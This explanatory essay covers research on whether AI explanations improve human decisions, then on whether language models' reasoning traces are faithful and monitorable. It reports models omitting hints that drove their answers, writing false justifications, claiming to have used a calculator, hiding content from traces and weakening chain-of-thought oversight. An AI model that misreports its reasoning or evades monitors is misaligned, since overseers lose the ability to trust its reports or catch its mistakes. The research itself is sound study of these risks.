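When the AI gave explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60, although the interval ran from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

It is plausible that feedback helps people benefit from explanations, but the data can't establish it. None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The most encouraging estimate, 0.30, is based on 24 results, and the true value could easily be zero. The best-supported finding is that people given explanations without feedback did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

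Security analysts often don't find out whether their decisions were right. An analyst who correctly closes a false alarm may never receive confirmation, and one who closes an alert about a real theft will learn of the mistake only if someone discovers it later. A security operations center could mix old cases with known outcomes into the queue and show analysts the answers afterward. The analysts Eriksson and Grov interviewed wanted something similar, a record of how earlier alerts of the same type had turned out.

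In a small pilot, people who had both explanations and feedback predicted more accurately than the model they were using. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model, whose curves they could inspect. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants practiced on 16 cases and saw the true number of rentals each time. On new cases, their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model.

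Every participant had the curves, so the pilot does not show whether people needed them. Common sense about wind and cycling may have been enough. The researchers tested whether a chatbot that answered questions about the model helped more than a fixed list of questions and answers, and it did not.

### Overreliance

An explanation can appear to improve decisions while increasing overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a model that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, they accept 85% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so they get 76 questions right, 68 where the model is right and 8 where it is wrong. An explanation that makes the model more persuasive might raise those acceptance rates to 95% and 90%. People would then get 78 questions right (76 + 2), but they would catch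 only two of the model's 20 mistakes instead of eight.

Those 20 mistakes may include the attacks that matter most to a security team, so experiments need to report people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely work through each explanation because doing so takes effort. Instead, they form a general opinion of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore it accordingly. On this account, an explanation can make the AI seem competent regardless of what the explanation contains.

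Researchers tested ways to make people think harder, called cognitive forcing. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

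The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so asking analysts which interface they prefer could lead a company to choose the worse one.

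Cognitive forcing also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A 30-second wait on each of 300 alerts would also add two and a half hours to a center's daily work. It would probably make more sense to require an independent judgment only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

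Making people decide first doesn't guarantee that they will read the explanation afterward. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, showed them the AI's suggestion, and then asked for a final choice. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling readers to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

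The researchers admit they hid the instruction too well. The case was also the easiest in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. Skimming did not hurt their accuracy either. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for answers that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on harder cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%. That average includes people who received no explanations, so it is not evidence that the explanations helped.

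Explanations may also have opposing effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. All of them saw a model's answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and about half also saw SHAP attributions. The attributions made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgment for the model's wrong one. But they also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong answers.

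This could explain why explanations have such a small average effect, if the benefit of understanding and the harm of extra trust largely cancel out. But the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the average effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People who had already followed the model may have reported more trust in it to justify their choices.

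### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance on AI as a choice about effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often accept the AI's answer unchecked. On this view, people are more likely to check when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer easy to check.

The experiment used mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could therefore catch every mistake by following the path, without solving the maze.

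The explanations made no clear difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, which were much harder to solve alone, the explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Turek reported a similar pattern from DARPA's program.

The form of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers wrote the same path out as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), people overrelied on the AI about as much as they did with no explanation. When they colored the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw that version. People also overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

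These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favorable case because the path effectively proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. A feature attribution for the backup alert doesn't let people check the answer this way, because it would look the same for a theft.

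*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld argue that describing the AI's reasoning usually does not allow this, and they think most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

### What an explanation could add

A disappointing experiment may mean that people ignored a useful explanation, or that the explanation had nothing to offer them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to separate the two. They calculate three quantities:

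- The value available in the case is the best score anyone could achieve using all the information in it, minus the best score possible without looking at it.
- The value people have not yet captured is that same best score, minus the best score possible from knowing only the decisions people make without the explanation.
- The value people obtain is their actual score with the explanation, minus their score without it.

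Suppose half of a set of alerts are real attacks. Giving every alert the same answer would be right 50% of the time. An ideal analyst, who drew every possible inference from the data in each alert, might be right 90% of the time, so the data can raise accuracy by up to 40 percentage points. If real analysts already get 80% right, explanations can add at most 10 points. If explanations raise their accuracy to 83%, the analysts have gained three of those 10 points.

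The three quantities can be calculated with a score other than accuracy. In a biopsy example, Guo and colleagues give 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and something in between for not doing a biopsy. A security team could similarly give more weight to a missed theft than to a wasted investigation.

They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for the ideal analyst. The software computes it from the case and the model's prediction, so it can't contain any new information about the case. This is why no explanation of the detector could supply the missing backup schedule. An explanation can help only because real people overlook things or combine them badly.

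Guo and colleagues then reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without explanations. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table gives the change in accuracy with each type of explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
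| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Opinions of books | Four types | 0 to +1 | |
| Opinions of beers | Four types | −2 to 0 | |

On the hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value, which left plenty of room for improvement. On the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people had not already taken into account. The researchers point out that this failure could have been predicted from a pilot study without explanations, which would have saved the expense of the full experiment.

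The hotel result is one of the clearest gains from explanations, but highlighting random words was enough to produce most of it. Those words don't show how the model reached its answer, though highlighting them may have made people read more carefully or trust the system more. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful. If the experiment had compared LIME only with no explanation, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from LIME's choice of words.

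Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations have to make an answer verifiable. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable on night-time traffic would not tell an analyst whether the backup alert was a theft, but it could prompt the analyst to rely more on other knowledge. This is a fair objection to treating the theory as a universal rule. Verifiability still seems a good guide to when people will catch a model's mistakes, which is a harder test than raising their average score.

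### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations help professionals catch a model's mistakes. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

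The clinicians began with two cases without AI, and their accuracy on these was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted parts of the X-ray. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

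| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations may still have a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians well below their unaided accuracy.

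According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to reject the prediction.

The result contrasts with LIME's test on wolves and huskies, in which most students noticed that the classifier relied on snow. Those students had studied machine learning and were asked to judge the classifier, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients and each saw only three biased predictions. Faint highlighting on an X-ray is also harder to interpret than a patch of snow. Explanations may therefore be more useful to people who audit a model before a hospital adopts it than to clinicians who use it on one patient at a time.

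Newer medical evidence also suggests that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that most influenced its prediction. The increase from adding highlights was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

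The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of them randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation and found that counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and those measures do not show whether anyone made better diagnoses.

Some clinical studies do report a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Participants could have scored perfectly by accepting all of the advice, so an explanation that merely made it more persuasive would have raised their scores.

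## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a security team gives the backup alert to such a model. Before closing the alert, the model writes: "50 gigabytes at 3 a.m. is far above normal for this server. But the destination is the company's own storage account, so this is probably a scheduled job." This text is a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. It is short and readable, and an analyst could easily take it for a record of how the model decided.

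### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If q is the question, t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the trace and a is the answer, the probability of a particular trace and answer is:

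P(t, a | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) × P(a | q, t₁ … tₙ)

The bar means "given". In the last term, the answer depends on the trace, so changing the trace can change the answer. Changing a post-hoc explanation, such as a SHAP attribution, does not change the answer it explains.

A language model can use its written reasoning to reach its answer. Asked for 47 × 36, for example, a model may write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. If someone changes 282 to 292 before the last step and the model answers 1,702, it was using the written numbers.

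A language model still receives the whole question when it computes its answer, so it can work from the question directly and ignore its written reasoning. It also does a great deal of calculation in parallel before producing each token, and the text includes only the token, not whatever else influenced the choice.

Unlike MYCIN, a language model does not keep a record of what produced its answer. It learned to write explanations from text by people, who often make their reasons neater afterward. Developers then usually train it further by rewarding correct answers. This favors written reasoning that leads to correct answers, whether or not it mentions everything that influenced them.

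A model writes the explanation in its final answer separately, after the trace. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, cites earlier work suggesting that the trace may be more faithful than this explanation. An analyst who sees only the final answer may therefore be reading the less faithful account.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that affected its answer, researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

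In triage, the hint might be a note on the alert that reads "Shift lead thinks this is the backup." Suppose the model escalates the alert without the note and closes it when the note is there, but its trace mentions only the volume and the destination. An analyst reading the trace would think the model closed the alert because of the destination.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one setup, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved multiple-choice questions as examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too. Across 13 tasks, such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The traces contained plausible reasons for the wrong answers but systematically omitted the pattern.

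Those models predate the training that produced today's reasoning models, which write long traces by default. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). One hint was a remark that a professor favored one of the options. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

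Calculating such a rate takes some care, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. When the researchers add hints, it switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the two other options four times, or about twice each. About two of the 30 switches were therefore probably chance. If seven traces mention the hint, the rate is:

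7 / (30 − 4/2) = 7/28 = 25%

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this almost every time, but they rarely mentioned the hint and often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer. This is worse than leaving out the hint, because a reader who checked the justification would be examining an argument the model had made up to fit the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, yet used one in its answer.

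When adding a hint to a question changes the model's answer, the hint test gives strong evidence that the hint influenced the answer, and anyone can check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. The test does not show that the rest of the trace is false, or how often traces omit influences other than planted hints.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that the test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A trace has to compress a large parallel calculation into words, so it will always leave things out. A hint can also change the steps a model writes without appearing in them. For example, the shift lead's note might lead the model to examine the destination first, and the destination might then actually decide the case. When Zaman and Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, more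 than half of those traces passed in some models.

They also propose a measure called faithful@k, which gives a model several attempts to produce a faithful trace. If each attempt has an independent probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 25%, five attempts would give a 76% chance. This suggests that many models can mention the hint, but it doesn't help an analyst who reads a single trace. Chen and colleagues found that traces without the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so a shortage of space doesn't fully explain the omissions.

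Whether the trace is incomplete or unfaithful matters less to someone who has to act on it, though the distinction is fair. If the shift lead was guessing, an analyst needs to know that the model's conclusion depended on the guess.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short at different points and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer stays the same however little of the trace is left, it probably did not depend on the trace, which may be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

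They summarized the result as the area over a curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that differ from the one the full trace produced. Suppose a trace has four sentences. With none of them, 40% of answers differ from the full-trace answer. With one, two, three and four sentences, the figures are 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, so the average is 20%. A score of 0 would mean that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

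In another test, the researchers replaced one step with a mistaken one and let the model continue from there. When the altered reasoning led to a number that was not among the answer options, the model often chose the closest option. This is good evidence that the model was using the written steps in those cases.

Models' reliance on their traces varied greatly by task and was far higher for arithmetic word problems than for easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole trace with meaningless filler, which allowed the models the same amount of computation but did not improve their answers. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the benefit did not seem to come from information hidden in its exact wording.

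They also found that larger models were less faithful by this measure on most tasks. A model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, relied on its traces more than much smaller or much larger models did. But a re-examination, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that the measure correlated strongly with the models' accuracy. A model that can answer a question without a trace will give the same answer when someone removes the trace, so the test partly measures how easy the question was for that model.

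An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the planted mistake without writing the correction down. It might also have reached the answer in two ways, one through the trace and one directly from the question, so that removing either left the answer unchanged.

If the answer does change, the trace affected it, but the trace may still leave out other causes. In the triage example, deleting the sentence about the destination might make the model escalate the alert. That would show that the sentence contributed to the original answer, but the shift lead's note could have contributed too. Lanham and colleagues accept that passing their tests does not guarantee faithfulness.

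*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the broader criticism that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to address this by corrupting individual reasoning steps and taking measurements inside the network.

### Contradictory reasons for ordinary questions

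Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planting hints or corrupting steps. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Unless the rivers are the same length, one answer should be yes and the other no.

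When asked whether one thing was greater than another, and then the reverse, some models answered yes to both questions or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The two traces might give different lengths for the same river, or judge the comparison by different standards. Each trace could look fine alone, but together they suggest that the question's wording pushed the model toward one answer and that it wrote reasons to fit.

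The table shows how often this happened in some of the models.

| Model | Share of question pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a reasoning trace | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did far better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04% is one pair in 2,500, yet the same model mentioned Chen's hints only 25% of the time. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues included only cases in which they knew that something had influenced the model, and measured how often the trace mentioned it. Arcuschin and colleagues included all their question pairs, and in most of them there may have been nothing to lead the model into a contradiction.

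The low rates suggest that one kind of error is uncommon, but the test can miss others. If a model always picks the more famous river as the longer one, it will answer both questions consistently, and its traces may never mention fame. A contradiction can also be a simple mistake if the model recalled a length wrongly in one of the two runs, so researchers have to look for a consistent pattern.

An analyst could adapt the method without special software by asking a triage model neutral questions about the backup alert in separate sessions, first "Should this be escalated?" and then "Should this be closed?" If the model answered yes to both, at least one of its traces would be a poor guide to what should happen next. Asking the model to argue that the alert is a theft, and then that it is harmless, would be a weaker test because it would only show that the model can argue either side.

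Models can also keep a conclusion when the evidence changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that one model's justifications consistently favored continuing its task even after researchers gave it contrary evidence, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026).

### Is a trace an explanation?

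In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that traces are not necessary for a trustworthy account of how a model works, because people can study the model in other ways, and not sufficient, because a trace can be convincing while omitting or misstating what mattered to the answer. Of 1,000 recent papers that used traces, about a quarter mistakenly treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

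METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thinks a trace shouldn't be judged by whether it describes every step a model took. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that a trace doesn't do this, and proposes treating it as a scratchpad for work the model can't easily do otherwise, such as planning or remembering intermediate results. Like an engineer's rough notes, a trace may leave out much of the thinking and still show which calculation the model did.

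A language model has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through them once for each token. If a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of a calculation, it can do at most 100 steps that depend on one another before it writes a token. To do a calculation that needs 1,000 such steps and has no shortcut, the model has to write down intermediate results, which it can then read back in at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and conclude that written reasoning offers a valuable but possibly fragile view of what a model is doing.

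If this is right, the hint test covers the cases in which traces are least informative, because a model can copy a hinted answer in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about it. A comment on LessWrong, an online forum, made this objection to the paper by Chen and colleagues. A hint that gives away the answer makes even a hard question easy, so the paper's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions does not necessarily count against the idea that difficulty makes traces more faithful.

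METR tested the argument by changing the hints so that models had to do complex reasoning to use them. Instead of a note that the answer is C, the hint might be a long calculation whose result identifies the right option. When the models needed a trace to work out the hint, they almost always wrote the relevant steps. METR also built a detector that identified hint use with high accuracy, even when the trace didn't openly mention the hint.

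This is the best evidence that a trace can show how a model reached an answer, but it doesn't establish that traces are faithful in general, because a model may need to write down only part of its reasoning. A triage model might have to write out its comparison of 200 log entries to keep track of them, yet not mention that the shift lead's note determined how suspicious activity had to be before the model escalated it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines three levels of necessity and reports monitoring failures at all of them, in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

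The kind of task also matters. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in hidden numbers. Whether someone could detect the use of a hint depended less on the type of model than on the task and on access to the model's internals. One relevant property was whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning. If the answer to a multiplication is 1,692, the working has to lead to that number, which leaves little room for invention. A decision to close an alert could follow from many different reasons, so a false trace seems likely to be hard to spot in triage.

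Nevertheless, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that people and software looking for misbehavior can do far better by reading a model's trace than by seeing only its actions and outputs. Exame describes a more recent case with the opposite result. In a simulated security exercise, AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, review the records of another. Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

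The reviewer in that exercise was a model, and OpenAI did not report how many records the model reviewed or why it did worse. Models from the same family may share blind spots. But a persuasive justification could plausibly make a human reviewer do worse too, as explanations have in some experiments on overreliance. For example, an analyst who reads "the destination is the company's own storage account" may not look up the destination.

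### Models that need fewer written steps

The scratchpad argument applies only as long as models have to write their reasoning down, and the best models now need to write down much less of it. AISI measured this by having models answer mathematics problems without writing any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, whereas no model AISI had previously tested had solved problems rated above about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

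*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, used a broader set of tasks to estimate the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time without writing out its reasoning. The model solved almost every task in the set, so the estimate is rough: 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The paper also cites an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes. Even the lower figures came much sooner than the same researchers had expected. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

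Astra improved most clearly on tasks that seemed to require sequential steps, such as following a chain of references from entry to entry. Written reasoning was supposed to be indispensable for these tasks. The number of hidden steps is still limited, but a much larger share of ordinary work now fits within that limit. If the prompt already contains the information, a model like Astra may need no written reasoning to triage an alert, a task that takes a person 10 to 20 minutes.

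The traces have also changed. The Stack reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI, Astra often writes shorter traces that "omit or weaken the evidence" a reader would need, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. AISI has also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when researchers tell them to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

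OpenAI's own research helps to explain the trend. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a trace when their perplexity is lower. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If each probability were 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers mainly want lower perplexity from the first stage of training. A decline in visible reasoning may therefore be a side effect of making models better, which would make it hard to avoid.

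Some changes to a network's architecture have also reduced how much of its work the reader can see. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can compute for longer before writing each token. If a network with 100 layers could pass through them ten times per token, it could do up to 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, before writing a token, instead of 100. The reader would then see a tenth as much of the work.

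OpenAI has said it is confident that architectural changes did not cause the decline it saw in Astra. The decline tracked the model's ability to do tasks without writing. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that architectural changes can matter in general, but outsiders can't check the claim without knowing how Astra differs from earlier models.

Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without a written trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. They call these measures imperfect proxies for faithfulness. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write out what it did. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect traces to become less informative as models become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) agree in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties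 that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A capable model's trace for the backup alert might now read only "Scheduled job, company storage. Close." The analyst can still look up the schedule and the destination, but the trace no longer gives much reason to think the model checked either. Running the model again several times without the shift lead's note would show whether the note mattered, but only someone who already suspected the note would think to try it.

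## Checking stated reasons against a model's internal computation

Running a triage model again without the shift lead's note can show that the note changed the answer, but not how. Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside the network for features that correspond to concepts, trace how those features affect one another, then change one and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can then compare the computation they traced with the reasons the model wrote.

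In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the findings, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method.

### Features and circuits

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through many layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons process the information at each token. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. The network is hard to read one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

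The Anthropic team therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million units called features. Training made this sum as small as possible:

(features' output − neurons' output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Minimizing the squared difference keeps the substitute accurate, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. On average, 235 of the 30 million features were active on any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so a feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas".

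Circuit tracing then follows the influence of features on one another, from the prompt to the output. For a given prompt, the influence of one feature on a later one is:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the feature "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activation of 1.5 and a connection of 0.4. "Say Austin" then receives 1 (2 × 0.5) from "Texas" and 0.6 (1.5 × 0.4) from "say a capital", for a total of 1.6. A real prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least important features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

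Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### Causal intervention

A causal intervention changes one part of a system and keeps the other starting conditions the same, to find out what that part does. It gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because two things can occur together without either causing the other.

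Suppose a triage model closes 90% of alerts when its "night-time" feature is active and 20% when it is not. The feature may cause the model to close alerts, or the model may close alerts about the company's backups because of their destination, and the backups happen to run at night. Researchers can switch the feature off on the night-time alerts and run the model again. If it still closes 90% of them, the correlation was misleading, but if it closes only 20%, the feature affected its decisions.

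In the Dallas example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The result is persuasive because the researchers had predicted this specific answer. Random damage to the network might have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but it probably would not have produced the capital of California.

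Interventions can also mislead. Networks often reach an answer by several parallel routes, so switching off a feature may leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using that feature. The researchers also usually push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value instead of zero, which may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. LIME and SHAP have a similar problem because they test the model on artificial inputs.

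### How the model adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95 without writing out any steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that it combines an estimate of the sum's size with a separate calculation of its last digit.

On the estimating path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

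When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the account is only approximately right. Suppressing the estimating features did not affect the last-digit path, as predicted.

The table-entry feature was also active in text that wasn't an arithmetic problem. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The feature for 6 + 9 was active because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

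When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is partly true, since 6 + 9 supplies the last digit. But the researchers found no carried 1, and the model got the tens digit from an estimate it did not mention. They found the same features when they traced the calculation again in the conversation where the model gave this explanation, so it had not switched methods.

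Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

In another set of examples, the model did write its reasoning before the answer. The researchers compared a problem it could solve with one it could not.

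| Problem | What the model wrote | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Steps based on the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
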